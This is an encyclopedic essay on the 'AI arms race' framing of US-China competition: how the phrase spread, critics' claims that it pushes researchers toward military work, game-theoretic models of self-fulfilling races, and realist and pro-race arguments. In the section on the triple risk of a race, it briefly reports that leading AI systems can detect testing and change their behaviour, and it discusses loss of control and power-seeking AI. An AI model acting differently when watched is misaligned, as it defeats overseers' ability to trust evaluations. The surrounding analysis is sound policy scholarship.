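# The AI arms-race framing and the pressure on researchers to build military applications

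## What "AI arms race" means and how the phrase spread

"AI arms race" is a common name for the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians, company executives, military officers and journalists use the phrase, as do campaigners who want the competition to stop. Some mean a race for weapons, others a race for chips and market share, and others a race to build a machine that can match people at most intellectual work.

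Critics of the phrase say that talk of an arms race shifts public money, contracts and rules toward military AI, which armed forces develop or use for anything from logistics and intelligence to targeting. They argue that this makes it hard for researchers to refuse military work or to work on anything else. Defenders reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it, and that helping one's own armed forces is a duty.

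### The terms of the dispute

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up military strength in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic case. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a numerical test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Military spending historically grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 to 25. Both states' spending must jump at the same time, their capabilities must be roughly comparable, and the pressure must come from the rivalry rather than domestic politics. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, though most look for a build-up above the normal rate. By Wallace's standard, a state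 that modernises its forces with a new technology is not yet in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

A security dilemma is a looser concept than an arms race. It arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Neither state has to want superiority, and military budgets don't have to jump. Scharre gives the example of poison gas. Germany's interest in chemical weapons before and during the First World War came partly from fear of French work on gas, and the result was more suffering for soldiers on both sides with no great advantage to either. Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter the rival, but it does damage when the rival responds in kind.

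Framing means describing a matter so that some features stand out and some responses seem natural. The arms-race frame describes AI development as a contest between states that one side must win, with military power at stake. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) shows how different groups framed the same chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it had trained on Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had built these to a lower specification so that it could sell them in China under US export controls. US officials described the chip as a leak in those controls, which made DeepSeek's success a reason for more of them. Writers for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua described the chip as proof that the blockade had failed. People on Reddit mostly discussed what it meant for Nvidia's share price.

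Securitisation goes further by presenting an issue as a threat to national survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did this in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that he wrote "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy construction.

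A general-purpose technology is one used across the whole economy. Electricity is the standard example, and Scharre puts AI in the same class. Dual-use research or technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, software that picks out vehicles in satellite photographs can help a relief convoy or an air strike. Because AI is both general-purpose and dual-use, a speaker can present almost any advance in it as a military gain, and almost any military programme as an investment in the wider economy.

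### Three competitions under one name

In its narrowest sense, "AI arms race" means that states are competing to field weapons that rely on AI, including autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Much of the worry is about speed. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. Even in this narrow sense, there may be more than one race. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a forum in an academic journal, describes several overlapping competitions, including in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare.

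A much broader use concerns economic and technical leadership, meaning who makes the best chips and models and whose products the rest of the world adopts. David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Although this appears to be commercial competition, *Are the United States and China locking themselves into an Artificial Intelligence 'arms race'?* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) explains the term "arms race" by pointing to the long-term economic and security consequences of general-purpose technologies.

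The industrial revolution shows that a lead in ordinary civilian technology can turn into military power, but that this takes decades and most of the work is not on weapons. Between 1830 and 1890, by Scharre's figures, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while output per head in Russia, which industrialised late, grew by 7 percent. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. The current competition also involves more than two countries. Chatham House (2026) finds that geopolitical tension and the growth of dual-use AI are pushing more countries to build their own capabilities.

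The remaining use concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, has an entry called *AI arms race* that defines the phrase as several parties "trying to be the first to develop machine intelligence technology". The stakes come from the idea that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify that expectation as one of the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, but they think the same assumptions make such a race extremely dangerous. Unlike competition for markets, a race to AGI has an end point, and coming second may be worth nothing.

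The difference has affected US policy on chips. Officials under President Biden who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Several of President Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and Sacks argued that if it is not, America does better when Chinese AI runs on American chips. Both camps said they were trying to win the race with China.

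The United States and China may also be pursuing different goals. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise finds that China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

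In practice, speakers combine the three, sometimes deliberately. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* summarises a study by Stefka Schmid and colleagues that found economic and security interests mixed with a desire for status. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, interprets the American military's 2026 AI strategy as an "intentional convergence" of defence modernisation, economic competitiveness and geopolitical influence. A reader therefore has to ask which competition the speaker has evidence for, since figures on data-centre construction, for example, are weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

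### From a warning to an official phrase

Writers on advanced AI discussed races before the phrase reached the newspapers. The paper "Racing to the Precipice" appeared in 2013, and *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an early Center on Long-Term Risk essay on the same worry, cites it. Both were about AGI, and few people outside a small circle read them.

The phrase reached the wider public through an open letter against autonomous weapons, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI, helped organise it. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories. The total later passed 34,000.

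The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years and, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no rare or costly materials. Once one major power pushed ahead, others would follow and mass-produce them. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The letter framed the key question as "whether to start a global AI arms race" or to prevent one, and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

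The letter covered only one class of weapon and expressly excluded cruise missiles and drones that humans steer. It also described the arms race as something that had not yet begun. Journalists picked up the wording at once. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) led with the signatories' line that starting a military AI arms race "is a bad idea". According to Scharre, the term then became a catchphrase for both critics and supporters of military AI.

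China's cabinet, the State Council, released a national plan for AI on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and speaks of building a first-mover advantage. China was to keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan.

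In the plan, the State Council wanted AI to strengthen national defence and called for two-way conversion of military and civilian research results, a deliberate policy of dual use. But it also wrote at length about an ageing population, health care, pensions and industrial upgrading, and admitted that China lagged in basic theory and high-end chips. American readers focused on the 2030 goal. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, American fears of losing an AI race to China began with this document.

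Six weeks later, on 1 September, Vladimir Putin took part in a televised lesson for the start of the Russian school year. Speaking of AI, he said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Many outlets repeated the claim in their headlines, including *Fortune* in Meyer's (2017) *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. The rest of his remarks spread less widely. According to the Associated Press report, *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017), he added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how. In his opening remarks, which the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) reproduces, he talked to pupils about choosing a career and told them to outdo their competitors abroad, adding that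 he did not mean enemies.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) credits Putin's remark with bringing AI from the laboratories "to the forefront of international politics". Elon Musk replied the same month with a list of contenders, quoted in *A Theory of International AI Coordination*: "China, Russia, soon all countries w strong computer science." By November 2017, race rhetoric was already the subject of a paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which notes that speakers used it in military contexts "but also more broadly". According to the paper, the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and states had announced ambitious goals.

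Over the next two years, people increasingly spoke of the arms race as already under way. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a US under secretary of defence who wanted more spending on AI, still said there might be an arms race but "we're not yet in it". In April of the next year, *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, described Putin's view as commonplace in the world's capitals and the arms-race narrative as still "emerging". A month later, in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, Mecklin (2019) complained that people often made a misleading comparison between AI and the nuclear arms race. By the end of that year the phrase had reached a US presidential debate, where the candidate Andrew Yang said the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China" (Pascal and Hwang, 2019). In 2020 the US Air Force's chief buyer, Will Roper, warned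 of falling behind in a "digital arms race".

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 renewed talk of an AI arms race. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. That month Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI, a data company that sells to the US military, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

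Official documents soon stated the race as a fact. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the words "America is in a race to achieve global dominance". President Trump repeated the idea that November in *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an executive order that set up a national programme of AI for science. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, though the challenges he listed were in areas such as critical materials, fusion energy and biotechnology.

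Both texts use the word "race". In January 2026 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, added the word "arms". Its AI strategy memo used the phrase "In the AI arms race" in passing, to introduce a requirement about modular software (Department of War, 2026). In June the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promised "technological overmatch against every adversary". In 2015 the people using the phrase "AI arms race" had wanted a ban.

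The phrase has not become standard everywhere. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, sets out to challenge an idea that its publisher says "has taken hold". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the White House's race-first, hands-off approach in the past tense. In November 2026, when Liu and Widder published their criticism of the phrase, Trump and Xi Jinping were about to continue their talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen.

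### The causal chain

Critics claim that the arms-race framing affects researchers in four steps: speakers use the frame; the public and politicians come to favour winning over caution; budgets, contracts and rules follow; and researchers are pushed toward military work. Each step needs its own evidence, and the spread of the phrase does not show that it had any effect.

The easiest link to check is whether speakers use the frame, but a simple word count will mislead. Griffin's 2018 sentence, for example, contains the phrase but denies that there is an arms race. The link would be confirmed if speakers asserted the race and attached military stakes to it in a growing share of speeches, documents and news reports. It would fail if most uses of the phrase were rebuttals or concerned only sales and patents.

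It is harder to show that the framing changed people's minds, because they may want to beat China for reasons unrelated to how anyone described AI to them. The cleanest test is an experiment in which researchers give two randomly chosen groups the same facts, put them in arms-race terms for only one group, and then ask both about regulation or military spending. A lasting gap between the groups would confirm the link, while no gap, or one that closed as soon as people heard the other side, would count against it. Politicians seldom take part in such experiments, so the evidence about them has to come from whether they changed position after hearing the argument or already held that position. People can also hear the framing without believing it. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker* as relayed by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an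 "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The reason a politician gives for a budget or rule may not be what caused it. Announcing a 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats such statements as evidence that the race story is a political tool which limits regulation. The statements show that politicians offer the race as a reason, but not whether Cruz would have voted differently without it. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* holds that people who declare an arms race are usually pressing for more spending, criticising incumbents or asking for protective measures. If that is right, the wish for money often leads to the race framing,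 rather than the other way round. Good evidence that the framing affects policy would be records of officials changing course because of the race argument, or military AI spending that rose above its earlier trend once the framing took hold and did not rise similarly where it was absent. Spending that had been climbing just as fast beforehand would be evidence against this, as would a jump that followed a concrete event, such as a rival's new weapon.

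The last link depends on whether researchers are "pushed" into military work. The 2015 signatories wrote that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons", but they had just signed a letter against such weapons and offered no survey. The link would be supported by evidence that the military share of research money is growing, that researchers change topic when the funder changes, and that people who decline military work lose grants, contracts or jobs. Plentiful civilian money, researchers refusing military work without penalty, or researchers taking it up because they believe in it would count against the link.

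Even if each of the four links holds, together they might not form a causal chain. A company can brief a minister in private and win a contract, in which case the frame affects budgets without changing public opinion. A real Chinese advance could also cause both the alarmed speeches and the extra spending, without either causing the other.

Talk of an AI race may also help create one. Liu and Widder describe how claims about a race are used to justify spending and restrictions, which are then cited as proof that the race exists. That would be a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it, as when depositors who fear for a sound bank withdraw their money and ruin it. To find one here, a historian would have to show that officials in Beijing responded to American race talk, or to the programmes it was used to justify, with measures they would not otherwise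 have taken. The historian would also have to show that officials in Washington then cited those measures as grounds for further action.

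## The case against describing AI as an arms race

Critics argue that describing AI as an arms race can do harm even if nobody is racing, and that it can help start a race, which would do far more harm. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered both risks in a 2018 paper that shared the best-paper award at that year's AAAI/ACM conference on AI ethics. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concentrated on how such talk could start a race.

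### Harm from the talk and harm from a race

Describing AI as a race makes caution look like a disadvantage. Hagendorff (2019) drew on the 2018 paper when he evaluated AI ethics guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. He warned that developers who believe they are in a race will see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them, and that research will be seen as a fierce competition instead of a worldwide joint project. This harm can occur even if there is no race. If legislators reject a safety rule because they think it would help China, the public loses the rule even if they were wrong about China.

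The word "race" also suggests a finish line. Writers in Lawfare argue that AI competition has none, because military AI development keeps adding dangerous capabilities. People who agree to put off safety work until the race is over may therefore never get back to it.

Once states or companies really are competing, the pressure no longer depends on what anyone says. A developer who tests a system for six months longer than a rival may come second, so each tests for less time than it would choose on its own. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh list this corner-cutting as a risk, along with a greater chance of conflict. The harms of the talk and the race are hard to separate in practice, since people can rush because they wrongly think others are rushing. Paul Scharre argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was this perception, rather than falling behind. Hagendorff thought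 the race made precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", though he believed a real one had long since begun.

States have taken risks before because they overestimated a rival. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) discusses the first atomic test, in July 1945, which went ahead despite worries about a catastrophe. The United States had built the bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one, but Germany never came close and had surrendered two months before the test. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* describes the late 1950s, when American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States had more long-range missiles. These cases only partly support the critics, because the Americans misjudged their rivals' progress but the rivalries were real.

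Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also give AI researchers a part in responding to the risks, although researchers come last in the causal chain. Their scarcity gives them some bargaining power with employers, and the public listens to them, as it did when they signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. But they can also spread the frame. A scientist who cites competition with China in a grant application makes it a little more normal for the next applicant to do so. The paper also sketches other ways of describing AI that might encourage cooperation, which a later section examines.

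### A fiction that could come true

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book, Ó hÉigeartaigh criticises the narrower idea that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses his account to explain why people believe such an advantage is possible. On this view, once AI can speed up AI research, a country with a small lead would improve its systems faster than its rivals, and the gap would widen. The leader would use its better AI to develop new weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, or cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Beyond a certain point, it could keep its lead indefinitely.

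Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees it is "plausible" that AI will at some point allow a leader to secure a lasting global advantage, but he considers it a fiction that China is already racing the United States to get there. He writes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom probably believe it. His claim concerns only the race to superintelligence. It would be wrong about AI competition in general, since China's 2017 plan openly referred to international competition and a first-mover advantage. The claim also depends on evidence about China's real priorities, which is discussed in a later section.

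The fiction is dangerous, he argues, because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. One of his co-authors gives an example of how this might happen in an article for Transformer. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This single remark does not show that Beijing changed any policy, but it does show how American wording could weaken people in China who favour restraint.

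China could also respond more drastically. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* addresses the heads of American AI companies who believe that the winner will take everything and that the main threat is an adversary getting there first. It warns that Chinese leaders might act pre-emptively if they took the prospect of Western domination through AI seriously. When American executives describe total victory to raise money in Washington, Chinese leaders may hear them too.

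According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to the 2026 Cambridge anthology on the arms-race idea argue that it is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature on a closely related phrase and attributes the "AI cold war" story largely to the securitisation of dual-use AI. It collects several objections, including that the story exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and produces militarisation that reinforces itself. The last objection is closest to the claim about researchers, because if each side's military programmes justify the other's, the military share of AI work could keep growing without anyone deciding that it should.

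### What a real race to superintelligence would risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung published in October 2026, warns that a race between the two countries would risk defeat, war and loss of control over AI.

The simplest risk of a race is losing it. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. If the winner would dominate the world, as Americans who call for a race argue, then another country could end up dominating the United States. If the United States starts a race that China would not otherwise have entered, it creates a risk of losing that did not exist before.

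A race would raise the risk of war partly by speeding up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some states might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which could automate a launch, is a precedent, and weaker states that are losing ground might find such a system attractive. Uncertainty about AI capabilities adds to the risk. Analysts can't count them the way they count planes and missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems.

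A state that fears a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this: leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But they also recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The United States and China could already go to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

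Not everyone agrees that speed makes war more likely. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has. On this view, faster development could make the world more stable by shortening that period. The argument holds only if the uncertainty ends when AGI arrives. If AI then improves itself quickly, governments may know even less about the balance of power than before.

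The remaining danger is that nobody controls the winning AI. Developers may specify the wrong goals, or train a system that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues note that today's leading systems can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Racing would leave less time to solve such problems and draw money and people away from safety research. It would also encourage secrecy, which makes public debate and joint research with the other side harder. Even if most projects were cautious, one careless project could be enough for a disaster. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

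How much power-seeking AI threatens human survival is disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the threat is large or that there is none. Their argument depends only on the risk being large enough that a government should not increase it without good reason.

Some people think the danger of losing control is itself a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in "Situational Awareness" that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down at the critical moment and work on safety, and would let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accepted American terms or lost a conflict without doing more damage than the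 United States could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. An American monopoly might also help a would-be dictator at home.

### The portrayal of China

In her 2024 article "Yellow Techno-Peril", Kerry McInerney argues that the rhetoric of a US-China AI arms race draws on anti-Chinese stereotypes. The title refers to the "yellow peril", the racist idea, common in the West from the late nineteenth century, that East Asians were a single mass threatening Western civilisation.

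Some recent race talk goes well beyond military comparisons. In February 2025 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to the US military, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes him as one of many people who responded to DeepSeek's success in such terms. She writes that many of them also saw the race as a battle over the future of human progress in which the Chinese had to be defeated.

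Such a stereotype can distort policy as well as insult people. An official who thinks of China as a single adversary that wants to dominate has no reason to look for Chinese scientists or regulators who want limits on AI, and will read ambiguous evidence as hostile. Sacks, by contrast, describes China as "a complex and pluralistic society with robust internal debate".

This criticism does not apply to everyone who worries about Chinese AI, because a person can fear what a one-party state would do with superintelligence without holding any view about Chinese people. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. To tell a stereotype from a judgement, a reader can ask whether the speaker would change their mind if Chinese policy changed.

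### The prophecy as a game

A simple game shows when believing in a race can cause one. Two states each choose whether to restrain their military AI or to arm, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the game is the same for its rival. The numbers are hypothetical.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
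| **This state arms** | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best if both show restraint. A state that arms alone does slightly worse, because an arsenal costs money and brings its own dangers. The worst outcome for a state is to show restraint while its rival arms.

Let p be the probability this state assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, since it brings 4 if the rival also shows restraint and 0 otherwise. Arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be greater than 2/3.

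Suppose officials start by putting p, the probability that their rival will restrain itself, at 0.75. Restraint has an expected payoff of 3 and arming 2.75, so they restrain. After a year of speeches and headlines about China's drive for dominance, they lower p to 0.5. Restraint is now worth 2 and arming 2.5, so they arm, although their rival has done nothing new. The rival sees them arming, lowers its own estimate and arms too. Each state now gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both restrained, and the officials who warned of a race can cite the rival's weapons as proof that they were right.

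The effect depends on officials' initial beliefs. If the same speeches had moved p from 0.95 to 0.75, nothing would have changed, because restraint would still have been the better choice. Talk can also change how officials rate the outcomes. If they come to believe that the loser of a race will fall under foreign domination, they may value restraining alone at −5 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice only if p is above 7/8, so officials who would have restrained at 0.75 will arm, even though they are no more suspicious of their rival.

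If arming alone is worth 5 and the rest of the original table stays the same, arming is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 3p + 2, which would require p to be greater than 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. A state in this position arms even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint, so claims about the rival's intentions don't affect its decision.

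The critics' argument depends on which game the United States and China are in, because a self-fulfilling prophecy is possible only in the version with 3. Game theorists call the version with 5 a prisoner's dilemma, and a 2025 RAND report on the race to AGI uses that term in its title. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the version with 3, in which each side would rather hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same.

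Much of the disagreement is about how likely a winner is to lose control of its AI. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 if the winner stays in control and 0 if it does not. If the chance of losing control is greater than one in five, winning alone is worth less than the 4 that each state gets from mutual restraint, so a state that fully trusted its rival would hold back. If the chance is one in two, winning alone is worth 2.5, and restraint is the better choice whenever p, the chance that the rival holds back, is above about 0.57. AI researcher Katja Grace made a related argument in Time in 2023. She wrote that a party to a classic arms race could at least get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. She said it also matters how much a slower pace improves safety and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

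Officials may not weigh the outcomes this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that future officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. The three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", used by people who were willing to risk nuclear war because they thought defeat was worse.

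### The realist objection

Realists in international relations hold that states must protect themselves because no higher authority can make their rivals keep promises. On this view, arms-race rhetoric describes a race that the payoffs cause. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies this reasoning to AGI. It argues that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. In this account, the winner would gain so much that both have to race, and each has a reason to launch an unfinished system before its rival does.

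Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but that no such certainty exists. A state can also influence what its opponent does through deterrence and cooperation. In the game, cooperation raises p, while deterrence makes arming alone less attractive. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, raising p is not enough, and the payoffs have to change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in no one's interest, not even the likely winner's, which would mean that the payoffs already favour restraint.

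Critics can also question how much a winner would gain. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead. The Lawfare article likewise describes AI knowledge as hard to keep secret and quick to copy. If they are right, a state that arms while its rival does not gains less than realists suppose. But this also weakens part of the critics' case, because a state has less reason to start a preventive war over an advantage that will not last.

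A common answer to the prisoner's dilemma is that states deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the other for cheating. This helps explain how rivals can keep an arms-control agreement even when neither trusts the other to honour it. It works less well if one side could win permanently, because the loser would have no later chance to retaliate. The belief in a decisive strategic advantage therefore increases the expected gain from arming alone and removes the threat of retaliation that might have prevented it.

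The realists' best point is that restraint may be impossible to verify. Even in a trust dilemma, each side needs good grounds for thinking that the other will hold back. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone could verify a ban on superintelligence, or whether states would accept the monitoring this would require. They add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. If Chinese officials cannot check what American laboratories are doing, more careful language from Washington will not bring their p above 2/3.

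Yet the same difficulty gives words more influence. During a naval race, each side could count the other's battleships and discount its speeches, but officials who cannot measure a rival's AI capabilities have to rely more on what its leaders say they intend. Recent American policy does not fit neatly with either the realist view that the stakes compel both countries to race or the critics' view that race talk drives policy. The US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions, even though American officials were talking about the race the whole time. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

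## The case for treating AI as a military race

Realists see the race as a trap that neither side can escape. The best-known defenders of the arms-race frame go further and want democracies to win. They argue that rivals are building military AI, that it will decide or deter future wars, and that a country that holds back will lose. They also argue that democracies would use military AI better than dictatorships would, and conclude that able researchers in democracies ought to help build it.

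The fullest official version of the case came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduces the commission's 2021 report, they told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called for "AI-ready" armed forces and intelligence agencies by 2025, a new academy for government technologists, and $40 billion for federal AI research as a "modest down payment". In its chapter on autonomous weapons, the commission opposed a global ban because it did not expect China or Russia to comply.

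Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, was more combative in *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023), an opinion article for *The New York Times*. He granted that fears about advanced AI were "not unjustified" but rejected any halt. "This is an arms race of a different kind, and it has begun," he wrote. He also acknowledged that Palantir had a stake in the debate. Others who took his side also had a stake, including Schmidt, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described as an AI investor.

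### Whether rivals are building it

Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications, and wrote that America's military rivals were already integrating AI into their forces. Chinese military texts support their account of China's intentions. Chinese officers expect "informatised" warfare, in which networks link sensors, commanders and precision weapons, to be followed by "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would be built into all of these and into large numbers of unmanned weapons. *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper, states that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that China would speed up its development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

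In *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 CNAS report based on Chinese-language military writing, Elsa Kania describes strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human minds, so that commanders would have to leave more of it to machines. She also found that Chinese officers had formed their early ideas about AI partly by studying American programmes. In its 2019 white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of provoking competition among the major powers and admitted that its own forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Both sides have real programmes and point to each other's, which looks like a security dilemma. Doctrine also records what officers hope to do, which may be well ahead of what their units can do.

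The evidence that China is racing to AGI is much weaker, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", he discussed what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He agreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh that China was not yet racing for superintelligence in 2024, but he thought it could catch up fast. He argued that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that its factories could make good enough chips, though at a higher cost. It could steal the rest, he thought, because American laboratories guarded their secrets badly and someone could pass on the key ideas in an hour-long call.

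This is a good argument for securing the laboratories, since better security in California does not threaten China. It is a weaker argument for an open national effort to reach superintelligence first, which the essay *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

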